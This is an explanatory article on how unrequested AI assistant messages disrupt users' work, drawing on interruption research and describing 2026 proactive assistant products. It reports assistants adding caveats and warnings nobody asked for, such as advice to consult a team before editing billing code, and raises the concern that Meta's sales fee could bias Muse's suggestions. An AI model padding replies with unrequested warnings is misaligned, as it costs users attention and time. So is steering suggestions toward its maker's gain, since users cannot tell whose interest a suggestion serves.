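# The cost of unsolicited AI assistant interjections to the user's work and goals

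## What counts as an unsolicited interjection?

An unsolicited interjection is anything an AI assistant says or shows that its user did not request, such as a suggestion, an offer, a question, or a warning at the end of an answer. Companies build assistants that interject because people often don't know what to ask for, but interjections take some of the user's attention. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades in research on interruptions, mostly those from telephones, messages and alarms.

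Suppose a programmer is trying to find out why an online shop's invoices come out one cent too high on some orders. She has established that the total is right when it leaves the discount function and wrong when it reaches the printed invoice, with three functions in between. She has read the first, found nothing, and is halfway through the second when a panel opens in her editor. The file has no tests, and the assistant offers to write some. She reads the offer, considers whether it would help, decides that it can wait and closes the panel. When she looks back at the code, she has to work out whether she had already checked the rounding step.

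The offer was sensible, and someone judging it out of context would probably call it helpful. It still disrupted her work, and how much depended largely on when it came.

An assistant's message is an unsolicited interjection if the user did not ask for it, though this test can be hard to apply. A reminder that a user sets for three o'clock is requested, even if it is unwelcome when it arrives. Someone who turns on a service that watches an inbox and picks out what matters has agreed to receive messages in general, but the software still chooses what to send and when, so those messages count as interjections. Remarks from a feature that the user accepted without noticing also count. *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI* (Selland, 2026) describes a chirpy voice that started speaking through earphones in the middle of a gym session. It was Workout Buddy, an Apple fitness feature that Selland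 had apparently agreed to while clicking through an update. Such consent is weak evidence that the user wanted the commentary.

Interjections come in three kinds. Unrequested advice includes suggestions, reminders and offers to do more work, such as writing tests. A check-in is a question asking the user to clarify an instruction, approve an action or say how they are feeling. A caveat is a warning, disclaimer or qualification that the assistant adds to a reply. Whether a remark is an interjection depends on what the user asked. A warning about a change to the billing code is an answer if the programmer asked whether the change is safe, but a caveat if she asked what an error message means.

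### Breaking in and adding on

The panel interrupted the programmer while she was working. Suppose instead that she had pasted the error message into a chat window and asked for an explanation, and the reply also included a paragraph on naming conventions and a note that she should consult her team before touching billing code. She had requested the reply, but it contained more than she wanted. It didn't interrupt her, because she had already put the bug aside to ask. She did spend extra time reading, and perhaps searching for the one line she needed.

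Research on interruptions applies directly to the panel. An interruption means suspending an unfinished task with the intention of returning to it, and experiments measure what happens to people who do this. The research applies to the padded reply only by analogy. The two are similar in that a longer reply keeps the user away from the bug for longer while she holds its state in her head. But we can't apply a laboratory figure for the time people lose after an interruption to a disclaimer, so the effect of padding needs separate evidence.

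When an assistant works unattended, it can be hard to say whether its messages are unsolicited. Meta (2026) describes its personal agent Muse, which can browse, book and send e-mail for its user, as continuing to work after people close the app. It returns when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before a purchase. The request for approval is in one sense part of the reply, because it belongs to a job the user requested. But by the time it arrives, it may interrupt something else the user is doing.

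### The course of an interruption

The standard timeline of an interruption comes from Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*. In their example, the phone rings during a conversation in an office. They call the conversation the primary task because it was already under way, without assuming that it matters more than the call. The table applies their stages to the programmer.

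| Stage | What it is | In the programmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Primary task | The task the user was doing when the interjection came | Reading a function in search of the extra cent |
| Alert | The signal that something else is waiting | The panel opens |
| Interruption lag | The time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task | The second or so in which she finishes the line she is on |
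| Interrupting task | Whatever the user turns to | Reading the offer, deciding, closing the panel |
| Resumption lag | The time between leaving the interrupting task and the first action on the primary task | Finding her place, up to the first useful scroll or keystroke |

People use the interruption lag to prepare for resuming their work. Trafton and his co-workers gave some volunteers eight seconds' warning before an interruption and gave the others none. Those with the warning did more to memorize what they had been doing and what came next, and they got back to work faster. Those without it also became quicker with practice. Because there were only 17 volunteers, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Trafton and colleagues also note that people in offices, who have more say over when they switch tasks, have a strong tendency to reach a logical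 stopping point before attending to an interruption. Such a point, between two steps when little has to be held in mind, is called a breakpoint.

When a phone rings, a person can use the gap between the alert and the call. An assistant's panel can remove this gap. When the full text of an offer appears in the user's field of view, the alert and the interrupting task arrive together, because the user starts reading the panel as soon as they notice it. A small icon that the user can open later would restore the gap.

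The timeline also assumes that the person comes back, which doesn't always happen. The colleague in the office may promise to find the other in twenty minutes and then forget, and the programmer may say yes to the tests and not think about the extra cent again until a customer complains.

### What an interjection can take

An interjection takes some of the user's attention whether or not she accepts it. The programmer had to read the offer, decide whether she wanted it, dismiss it, and then find her place again. Together, these four steps make up the attention cost. A false alarm, which is an interjection made when the user did not need it, has the full attention cost and no benefit.

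An interruption can also do harm that its length doesn't measure. If she returns from a ten-second interruption wrongly believing that she has ruled out the rounding step, she will search the wrong function for an hour. She may work faster to make up the time and end the day more tired. She may also have been in flow, the state of full absorption that the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described, and closing a panel does not bring it back. Designers also seldom consider the effort of turning the interruptions off. Selland spent most of several workouts looking for the off switch, and then found that Workout Buddy had a separate one for each type of exercise.

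Accepting the offer can also set the programmer back, because it moves her from her own problem to one the assistant is able to solve. The assistant writes some tests, she reviews them, one fails for a reason unrelated to invoices, and she fixes that. None of these steps is a mistake, and the file ends up in better shape, but by evening the invoices are still wrong.

Not every interruption is harmful. Trafton and colleagues say that interruptions usually disrupt the primary task, but they also cite earlier work in which interruptions improved performance by rousing people or relieving their boredom. Someone doing dull data entry might welcome the panel.

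### The task and the goal

The programmer's immediate task is to find the function that adds a cent, and her goal is for customers to receive correct invoices. An interjection can delay the task but still serve the goal. A test that ran the bad order through each function would have shown her where the total changed, and it would detect the fault if it ever came back. If she had accepted that test, she might have lost fifteen minutes but been better off by the end of the week. If the panel had offered, perhaps in the same words, tests for some other part of the file, she would have lost the fifteen minutes without helping her task or her goal.

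(Psychologists use "goal" more narrowly. For Trafton and colleagues it is an intention to perform some action in the future, such as a mental note to pick up at a particular point. In the terms used here, that is a part of the task.)

Companies that sell assistants of this kind defend interjections by pointing to the user's goals. OpenAI first let ChatGPT open a conversation with a feature that prepared personal updates from the user's chats and calendar. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argues that question-and-answer use is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves the next step to the user. This is the best general case for interjecting, and it is a strong one, because nobody asks about a price cut they haven't heard of. In one of the company's later examples, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The assistant notices, checks the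 shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Most people would interrupt almost any task for a minute to get $300, though they might still prefer to hear about it during a break.

It also matters whose goal an interjection serves. Shopping is the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps complete a sale. The fee gives Meta a reason to prefer some suggestions to others, and users can't easily tell whether a suggestion is meant to benefit them or Meta. This doesn't show that Muse pushes people towards purchases they wouldn't otherwise make.

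### The Office Assistant

People arguing about unrequested help often cite the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft introduced in Office 97. By default it was a paperclip, which nearly everyone calls Clippy. It was best known for appearing when someone began typing a letter and offering to help. Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and joked in its advertising that the character was redundant.

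Clippy became the standard example because its failure is easy to see. When a user typed a salutation such as "Dear", the program inferred that they were writing a letter and interrupted them to offer help. That inference will usually be right, but a salutation doesn't show whether the writer needs help, and most people who type one know how to continue.

Commentators still disagree about the lesson of Clippy. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler (2026) places it in a long line of disappointing assistants, from an Apple concept video to Microsoft's Copilot, and concludes that in each case the technology wasn't good enough. Selland thinks the manner was at fault, and calls today's intrusive assistants "Clippy with an LLM as a backend" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Better models would solve the problem if Siegler is right,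 but they may make it worse if Selland is, since a more capable assistant has more to offer and so more occasions to interrupt. The programmer's case partly supports Selland, because the offer of tests was competent but came at a bad moment.

The research has a similar split. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of timing in always-on assistants, finds two bodies of work that hardly cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers worked out the cost of interruption with some rigour, but they had no assistant that could do much once it had the user's attention. Since 2024, others have built capable assistants but have rediscovered the cost only in pieces, such as a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental load.

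### The assistants of late 2026

Those assistants are now consumer products. Google introduced Daily Brief in its Gemini app in May 2026 and made it free for American users in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). Meta's Muse became available on 8 September, and Meta advertises that it can "make suggestions unprompted" and act on details a person mentioned only once. Zuckerberg said on the company's October earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up within about six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily.

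OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. At first only Pro subscribers could use them. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave two reasons for the limit: the feature needs a lot of computing power, and a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. On 2 December the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. In its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask" and gives the television refund as one example.

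Anthropic's entry is the most explicit about restraint. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app that sends one short brief each morning and after that messages the user "only when something needs your attention". The morning brief is sensible because it combines many small interjections into one and, for many people, arrives before work begins. The rest of the promise depends on how well the software judges what needs attention. Duet opened on 21 October as a research preview, with a waiting list, for paying subscribers in the United States.

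Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, adds GrokBot, Microsoft's Copilot and a start-up called Instinct to the list, and argues that unprompted contact will make this generation succeed where earlier ones failed. Instinct messages new users as soon as they start to tell them what it can do. Siegler, an investor and blogger, thinks this solves the problem of not knowing where to begin. These messages are also interjections about the product, sent before the user has a task for it.

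Siegler reports being amazed daily by messages that point out a forgotten deadline or a related e-mail, and thinks that saving even five minutes per task soon adds up. That estimate doesn't subtract the time spent on unhelpful messages. Siegler also warns that an assistant that is too forward will annoy people into turning it off. Selland disconnected Muse almost immediately, partly out of distrust of Meta.

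## Why is an interrupted task hard to resume?

When the programmer closed the panel and looked back at her code, she couldn't say whether she had already checked the rounding step. The code hadn't changed, and she still knew she was looking for an extra cent. The best-developed explanation treats this as ordinary forgetting. Unused intentions fade like other memories, and newer intentions interfere with them. Altmann and Trafton (2002) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Memory for goals*, and later experimenters have used interruptions to test it.

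Many earlier theories assumed that goals sit in a stack, where a new goal goes on top and the previous one is still intact underneath when the person has dealt with the new one. Altmann and Trafton argue that researchers adopted the stack because it let them study problem solving without a full theory of memory, and that psychologists later mistook it for a fact about the mind. If memory did work like a stack, the programmer would lose little more than the few seconds she spent on the panel.

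### The most active goal

In the model, every goal has a level of activation that rises with use. When the programmer tries to recall what she was doing, memory returns whichever goal is most active at that instant, and that goal directs what she does next. Activation also fluctuates at random, so when two goals have similar levels, memory sometimes returns the one that is usually less active.

When a user stops using a goal, its activation in memory decays only gradually, so old goals linger as mental clutter. Altmann and Trafton measure this clutter by the interference level, which is the average activation of the most active goal other than the one the user needs. The needed goal will usually come to mind if its activation is above this level, but usually not otherwise.

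A new goal therefore has to become more active in memory than the older ones. The user strengthens it by repeatedly bringing it to mind, at most about ten times a second. Altmann and Trafton estimated from people's timing on a puzzle that this takes a second or two per goal. Strengthening the goal for longer would make it easier to recall reliably, but it would also interfere with her later goals for longer once she had finished with it. If she seriously considers the offer of tests, she forms a new goal, which stays in memory after she closes the panel.

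To return to the bug, she has to revive a goal that a newer one has overtaken. According to the model, she can do this only with a cue, something she sees or thinks of that is linked to the old goal and raises its activation. The link forms when she has the cue and the goal in mind together, so it has to form before she leaves the task, and the cue has to be present again when she returns. A good cue is hard to overlook and points to few other goals. The line she was reading might work if it is still under her cursor. A comment such as "check this" would not help much if every function had one.

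### A worked example

Leaving cues aside, Altmann and Trafton calculate a goal's activation from how often and how long ago the person used it:

activation = ln(n/√T)

Here n is the number of times she has used the goal, T is the number of seconds since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Activation rises with each use and falls over time. Because of the square root, twice as many uses offset four times as many seconds. Trafton and colleagues note that this simplified equation fits behaviour for up to a few tens of seconds. A fuller version that accounts for how long ago each use occurred may do better over longer periods.

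Suppose the programmer has been reading the second function for ten seconds and has brought her goal to mind ten times. The table compares a short interruption with a long one.

| Moment | Her goal | The interrupting goal | Which is more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the interruption | 10 uses in 10 seconds: 1.15 | none yet | hers |
| After a 3-second interruption | 10 uses in 13 seconds: 1.02 | 3 uses in 3 seconds: 0.55 | hers |
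| After a 30-second interruption | 10 uses in 40 seconds: 0.46 | 10 uses in 30 seconds: 0.60 | the interrupting goal |

The example only illustrates how the parts of the model fit together, since nobody can count how often a person thinks of a goal, and different counts would give different results. If she had thought of the bug twice more during the long interruption, her goal's activation would be 0.64, slightly ahead, but random fluctuation could easily reverse that lead. A cue adds its own activation to these figures, which is what makes it possible for people to return to a task after a long interruption.

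The equation also implies that most of the damage comes early. The first 30 seconds away take 0.69 off her goal, and the next 30 take only 0.28.

### Longer and harder interruptions

Hodgetts and Jones's *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* tested the effect of an interruption's length, using a puzzle in which people move coloured disks between three pegs to match a picture. The players planned all their moves in advance. On some problems, the program made them fill in a short checklist about their mood after the third move. In the first experiment, 20 students took about 2.7 seconds to make the fourth move without an interruption, 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one.

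In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis measured how quickly people resume a task after an interruption. Volunteers programmed a simulated video recorder, but every few seconds they had to switch to tracking a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, with 12 students, the first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds, against 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work. The second experiment, with another 12, used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The delay before the first click, called the resumption lag, rose steeply with the length of the interruption at first and began to level off once interruptions reached about 15 to 25 seconds. On the fitted curve, the lag is about 1.2 seconds after the shortest interruption and 1.8 seconds after the longest. The error rate on the first step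 after an interruption also rose, from 2% after 3 seconds to 10% after 38 seconds or more.

This curve may explain why some earlier researchers thought an interruption's length didn't matter. One well-known study compared interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes, and found that neither did measurable harm. Monk and colleagues point out that most of the decay is over by 30 seconds, and that measures of overall performance can hide a delay in the first action after an interruption.

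A harder interruption also makes a task slower to resume. In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues gave 36 students one of three things to do during the break. The resumption lag averaged 1.3 seconds for those who looked at a blank screen, 1.6 for those who followed the aeroplane, and 1.8 for those who had to judge whether each letter they heard came earlier or later in the alphabet than the previous one. Each extra second of the letter task added more than three times as much delay as an extra second of blank screen. Monk and colleagues think that people can rehearse what they were doing during an easy interruption but not during a hard one.

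Hodgetts and Jones found the same order when every interruption lasted nine seconds. The next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after a series of easy sums and 6.8 after one hard sum. They doubt that rehearsal explains the differences, because people with a blank screen could rehearse and still took longer than people who weren't interrupted. They suggest instead that a hard task uses some of the activation that would otherwise keep the old goal active in memory. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

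In another of their experiments, 24 students did the sums either in the middle of a puzzle or between two puzzles. Hard sums slowed the students more than easy ones did when they came mid-puzzle, but the difficulty made no significant difference between puzzles. Someone who has just finished a puzzle has no unfinished plan to remember, which is the main argument for holding messages until a breakpoint.

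### Preparation and cues

If people need a cue to resume a suspended goal, they should do better when they have a moment to link the two before an interruption. Trafton and colleagues tested this by giving some of their 17 volunteers an eight-second warning. The volunteers thought aloud while equipping tanks in a complicated computer game. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the program interrupted them for about 30 seconds and had them classify objects on a radar screen.

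Participants who were warned of interruptions showed signs of preparing for an average of 13.5 out of 30, compared with 3.1 for those who weren't warned. In 62% of cases they noted what they meant to do next, and in the rest they noted what they had just been doing. Most of these notes (79%) referred to something visible on the screen, such as a tank's load. This fits the idea that people use their surroundings as cues, although the experimenters had removed two of the most useful cues by moving the cursor to a corner and deactivating every window.

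The warning gave a significant advantage only in the first of three sessions, before practice helped people who got no warning to catch up. It also took more time than it saved, since people waited eight seconds and resumed only about four seconds faster. Trafton and colleagues think one or two seconds would have been enough. Even after practice, people took about a second longer to resume than to make an ordinary move, which may simply be the time it takes to switch between tasks.

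Hodgetts and Jones tested the cues more directly with their disk puzzle in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*. In one experiment, 24 students saw the mood checklist in three forms. The fourth move took 6.7 seconds when the checklist covered the whole screen immediately, 4.9 seconds when it appeared in a corner and left the puzzle in view, and 4.8 seconds when it covered the whole screen after a two-second pause. The pause helped as much as leaving the puzzle in view throughout, which suggests that the moment of leaving the task matters most. As with Trafton's warning, though, the pause saved no time overall, because it took two seconds and saved slightly less.

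Hodgetts and Jones then changed the colours of the disks during the interruption, leaving the required moves the same. The 26 students took 5.7 seconds to resume when the colours had changed and 4.8 seconds when they had not. In a second group of 26, changing the colour of the pegs made no difference, presumably because nobody had used it to plan a move. A last experiment, with 40 students, varied both the disk colours and whether there was a three-second pause before the interruption. The pause helped only if the disks kept their colours, which is good evidence that people had used it to form links to what they saw. Hodgetts and Jones mention that people who saw new colours may instead have stopped to check whether their plan still worked.

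### Losing the place but not the goal

In the worked example, a three-second interruption does no harm because the old goal is still well ahead. But short interruptions do cause a particular kind of error.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick taught 300 students a repeating cycle of seven decisions, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At U the students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, at N whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, at R whether a character was red or yellow, and so on. Every stimulus allowed all seven decisions, so the students could not tell from the screen which one was due. About every six steps, they were interrupted and had to type a few characters into a box.

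An interruption that required typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average and raised the rate at which people went to the wrong step from 1.8% to 5.8%. One that required typing two characters took 2.8 seconds and raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The increase occurred only on the first step after the interruption. When people went to the right step, they carried it out as accurately as usual.

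People also resumed without obvious hesitation. After the longer interruptions they took 3.0 seconds over the next step instead of 2.7, and after the shorter ones they were no slower than usual. They sometimes resumed in the wrong place, but most of these errors were small, and people tended to repeat the step they had just done rather than skip one.

The students had lost track of which letter they had reached, though they remembered that their goal was to work through UNRAVEL and knew the order of the letters. One way to find one's place is to recall the last step and take the next one. But the memory of the last step competes with memories of the steps before it, which are almost as recent and very similar.

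Under this equation, the latest step can quickly lose its advantage. Suppose, again for illustration, that the programmer formed a memory of one step three seconds ago and of the step before it six seconds ago, and has used both equally often. The newer memory leads by 0.35. After a three-second interruption the lead is 0.20, and after 30 seconds it is 0.04. So even if her goal of finding the bug stays far ahead of the panel's offer, she may find it hard to tell her memory of the rounding step from her memory of the line above it.

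Altmann and colleagues doubt that the passing of time is the whole explanation, because the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step of the task. They suggest that while a person attends to one step, activation also spreads to the next, so that it is ready when its turn comes. An interruption takes attention away from the current step and stops activation from spreading to the next one. On this account, even a very short message does harm by making the person think about something else.

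The UNRAVEL task was unusually hard to resume because it had many similar steps and no visible record of progress. Most real work makes it easier to find one's place. A half-written letter, for example, shows where the writer stopped. Debugging is closer to UNRAVEL, because reading a line and ruling it out leaves no mark on the file.

### Fading or suppression?

The explanations so far assume that the old goal fades or that other memories compete with it. A rival explanation is that people suppress a task when they switch away from it, and need extra time to undo the suppression when they return. The idea comes from research on switching between simple tasks. People are slower on the last task in the sequence A, B, A than in the sequence C, B, A, as though A were still partly suppressed.

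In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) tested whether people suppress the step they are on when an interruption comes. Participants judged digits in a fixed order of steps, for instance by colour, then as odd or even, then as larger than five or not. Sometimes a different judgement interrupted them before the third step, which repeated the second step in some sequences and was new in others. If people do suppress the interrupted step, they should be slower to repeat it than to start a different one.

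People were faster when they returned to the same step, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds in three experiments with 48 people analysed in each. The researchers had predicted the opposite and had registered the first two experiments in advance, which makes the result more convincing. In those two experiments, the sequences with a repeated step contained fewer kinds of judgement to remember. The third experiment removed that difference, and the result held.

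The step people had just been doing therefore seems to stay active during an interruption. This is evidence against suppression, at least of the latest step and when the interruption is a single quick decision. It doesn't prove that fading causes the delay. Monk and colleagues concede that competition from other memories could produce much of what they attribute to decay, and longer interruptions allow more of both. The difference between decay and competition hardly matters for someone designing an assistant, since in either case an interruption does more harm if it lasts longer or gives the user more to think about.

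### Some moments within a task are worse

The puzzle experiments showed that it is better to interrupt someone between two problems than in the middle of one. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) asked whether some points within a problem are worse than others. They gave 48 psychology students a sequence of six judgements, arranged so that people would tend to remember it as two groups of three. An interruption of two or four seconds came before the second, third or fourth judgement.

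They expected the fourth position to be the best place for an interruption because it falls between the groups. Someone who resumes there needs to know only which group comes next, whereas someone who resumes in the middle of a group also has to find their place in it. They also expected that suppression, if it occurred, would make the third position especially bad in sequences such as A-B-A, where people have to return to a judgement they have just left.

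Interruptions before the third judgement did disrupt the task more than those before the second or the fourth. But the pattern was the same whether or not the sequence went back to an earlier judgement, so suppression again does not explain it. The smaller disruption before the fourth judgement fits the idea of a boundary between groups. The smaller disruption before the second needs another explanation, possibly that a person who has completed only one step of a group has little to mix up.

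The students lost time even though the order of the judgements was in front of them as a row of letters. The row listed the steps but didn't mark the current one.

### What this implies for an assistant's message

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. Most of the volunteers were students, the tasks were artificial, and people could not ignore the interruption, whereas a user can ignore an assistant's panel. The delays were mostly seconds or fractions of a second, and the effects on realistic work need separate evidence. What follows is inference from the mechanism.

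Even a short message can disrupt the programmer's work. If she reads a one-line offer in three seconds, she has been away for about as long as the students whose sequence errors doubled. The harm depends on whether she pays attention to the message and whether she is keeping her place in her head. It would be easy to miss, because someone who resumes in the wrong place may do so without pausing. A company that recorded only how soon its users started typing again could conclude that the offer had done no harm.

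Visible cues to the user's place should help her resume. The simplest are the ones she already has, so a message should not cover the code, move the cursor or scroll the file. The assistant should also leave the text she was working on unchanged until she returns to it. If it tidies a function while she reads its offer, it may disrupt her cues, as Hodgetts and Jones did when they changed the colours of the disks, even if the tidied function is better. An editor could also mark the last line she had read or changed. The mark would have to be there before the message arrived, since a cue works only if she has already connected it with what she was doing.

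An alert that announces a message should be plain. In pilot studies, Trafton and colleagues warned volunteers of a coming interruption with a countdown, and the volunteers watched it instead of preparing for the interruption. The more information an alert contains, the more it becomes an interruption itself, which is another reason to prefer a small icon to a panel that shows the whole offer.

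## What do interruptions cost in time, errors, stress and flow?

In laboratory tasks, people usually take only an extra second or two to resume after an interruption. Studies that looked for larger costs in tasks resembling office work or programming have had conflicting results. In one well-known experiment, people spent less time on their work when someone kept interrupting them.

### Faster work and more stress

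*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails as quickly, correctly and politely as possible. During two batches, a "supervisor" in another room telephoned or sent an instant message every two minutes, and the participants had to respond at once. In one of these batches the supervisor asked about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the questions were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

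| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1 to 20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The first row leaves out the time people spent answering the supervisor. Mark and colleagues subtracted it to find out whether the emails themselves took longer, so the result doesn't mean that interrupted people finished earlier in total. With a question every two minutes, people would have answered about ten per batch, and the saving of roughly two and a half minutes would disappear if each answer took more than 15 seconds.

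The emails were also a little shorter, though the difference was statistically significant only for the related questions. In that batch people wrote 7% fewer words in 11% less time, so writing less explains only part of the time saved. The interruptions had no significant effect on errors or on politeness, which the experimenters scored by counting greetings and words such as "please". Mark and colleagues think people who expect interruptions speed up and write less to make up for the time they will lose. They add that people may still have been slow just after each interruption and then hurried to catch up. The experiment couldn't detect this because it timed only whole batches.

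After about 20 minutes of hurried, interrupted work, people rated their stress about a third higher than after uninterrupted work, and reported more frustration and effort. Their stress ratings were still below the middle of the scale. Mark and colleagues don't know whether people would get used to such interruptions over a whole day or feel steadily worse.

Questions related to the emails were no less disruptive than unrelated ones. In an earlier field study, office workers had told Mark that interruptions about their current work were beneficial. But the supervisor's related questions in the experiment only shared a topic with the emails and didn't help anyone answer them. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when an assistant interrupts the programmer to say which function adds the extra cent. It does suggest that an offer to write tests can disrupt her work even if it concerns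 the file on her screen.

### The 23-minute figure

Many websites state that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain their focus after an interruption. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) describes how the claim spreads, giving the example of the writer's colleague, who cited the figure in a company-wide message recommending an app for reducing distractions. The article traces the claim to the email experiment, but reports that the paper doesn't mention 23 minutes at all. It concludes that somebody must have misread the paper.

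The 23-minute figure comes from a different study by Gloria Mark, which she described in a 2006 interview with Gallup. She followed 36 managers, financial analysts, software developers, engineers and project leaders for three days and timed everything they did to the second. They resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they typically did about two other tasks.

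The figure therefore measures the time people spent away from a piece of work. Someone who leaves a report to take a call, deals with a budget question and then answers an e-mail may concentrate throughout and return to the report 23 minutes later without difficulty. The average covers only work that people resumed the same day. People also caused 44% of the interruptions themselves, so much of the delay may have been their own choice. Mark called 23 minutes "not so long" and was more concerned about the tasks in between, because they make the first one harder to resume and leave new windows and papers on top of it.

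The programmer can close a panel and look back at her code within seconds, so multiplying the 23-minute figure by the number of times an assistant speaks would overstate the time she loses. Ten offers a day would come to almost four hours. Still, the study shows that returning to a task isn't automatic. If she accepts the tests and turns to a colleague's message while the assistant writes them, she could easily be away from the invoices for 23 minutes.

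### What people do after an alert

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, used logging software to record how 27 people at Microsoft responded to e-mail and instant-message alerts. The software collected 2,267 hours of activity over two weeks. E-mail alerts arrived about four times an hour and instant-message alerts about three times. Nobody had to respond, but people switched to the relevant program within 15 seconds of 41% of the e-mail alerts and 71% of the instant-message alerts. When they put off responding to an e-mail alert, they waited about seven and a half minutes on average, and often used the time to finish a paragraph or paste in text they had copied.

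Iqbal and Horvitz found that people who switched to e-mail after an alert took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had been using. Those who had responded to the alert at once then needed another sixteen and a half minutes to get fully back into the suspended work. For instant messages, the two figures were eight and eleven minutes. People rarely dealt with only the one message. They also opened and wrote other e-mails and looked at other programs, which Iqbal and Horvitz call a chain of diversion. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using.

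Alerts are not the only cause of these absences. Someone who is tired of a spreadsheet is more likely to respond to an alert and also more likely to stay away, and everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their e-mail without an alert. The times also varied so much that a minority of very long absences must account for much of the averages. But the interviews and logs together suggest that people underestimate how long they are gone. Participants saw alerts as a way to stay informed and believed they decided for themselves when to switch.

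People also returned significantly faster to windows that were more than 75% visible than to windows that were less than 25% visible. This fits the experiments on visual cues, though people who mean to come straight back may also be less likely to cover their work.

A lack of notifications can also disrupt work. In a later field study, *Notifications and Awareness* (2009), Iqbal and Horvitz turned off people's e-mail alerts, and some people then interrupted themselves more often to check for mail. An assistant that reliably mentions what matters could save its user this checking. If users don't trust it to do so, both its messages and their own checking will interrupt them.

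Programmers' logs show long delays after a break, but the causes are harder to identify. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session after any inactivity of 15 minutes or more. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. In the smaller of the two sets of logs, which recorded movements in more detail, they looked at other parts of the code before editing in about 93% of sessions. They made a change within a minute 35% of the time when they resumed in the code they had last edited, compared with 16% when they looked around first.

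The logs don't show why each break began. A programmer may have gone to lunch, stopped at a convenient point, or spent the time reading documentation in a browser, which the software didn't record. Reading code isn't always a sign of recovery, either. A programmer tracking down a one-cent error might read for an hour before changing a line, even if nobody had disturbed her, and Parnin and Rugaber themselves suspect the longest delays are debugging. Their data are good evidence that programmers rebuild their understanding by reading after a long break, but can't be used to estimate the effect of a ten-second panel.

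### Quality and attention residue

Counting minutes and typing errors can miss harm to work that has no single right answer. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?* (2014), Foroughi, Werner and colleagues had 54 students outline and write three essays each. They interrupted the students while they outlined one essay and while they wrote another, and left them alone for the third. According to the blog Memory Key, interrupted students spent one minute out of every few on a sum or a word puzzle, and independent graders marked the essays on a six-point scale. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that interruptions reduce quality in complex, creative writing (quoted in Improbable Research, 2017).

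The time spent on puzzles didn't count towards the students' 12 minutes of working time. Interrupted students had as much time for the essay as the others, so lost time can't explain their lower marks. They may have lost their line of argument and started a simpler one. A second experiment, which allowed 20 minutes and interrupted students at random intervals, had similar results. These findings don't contradict the email experiment, because writing a 30-word reply with the help of a fact sheet doesn't require keeping track of an argument.

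An interruption can also harm the work a person switches to. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) uses the term attention residue for thoughts about one task that persist after someone moves to another. *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) summarizes Leroy's two experiments. In the first, 84 undergraduates did a word task that was either possible or impossible to complete, and half of them worked under time pressure. They then quickly decided whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the words came from the earlier task, and students who recognized those especially fast probably still had the task on their minds. Students who had finished the task under time pressure showed the least sign of attention residue.

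In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, those who finished the first task under time pressure also did best at a later task, assessing job candidates' CVs. They outperformed even those who had finished without time pressure. Leroy's explanation is that a deadline gives people a firmer sense that they are done.

An interrupted person has no such sense. If an assistant asks the programmer to approve a change to the billing code during her search, part of her attention will still be on the extra cent, and she may approve something she hasn't read properly. Nobody in Leroy's experiments had to approve anything, so this is an extrapolation, but a careless approval could do far more harm than a slow return to the bug.

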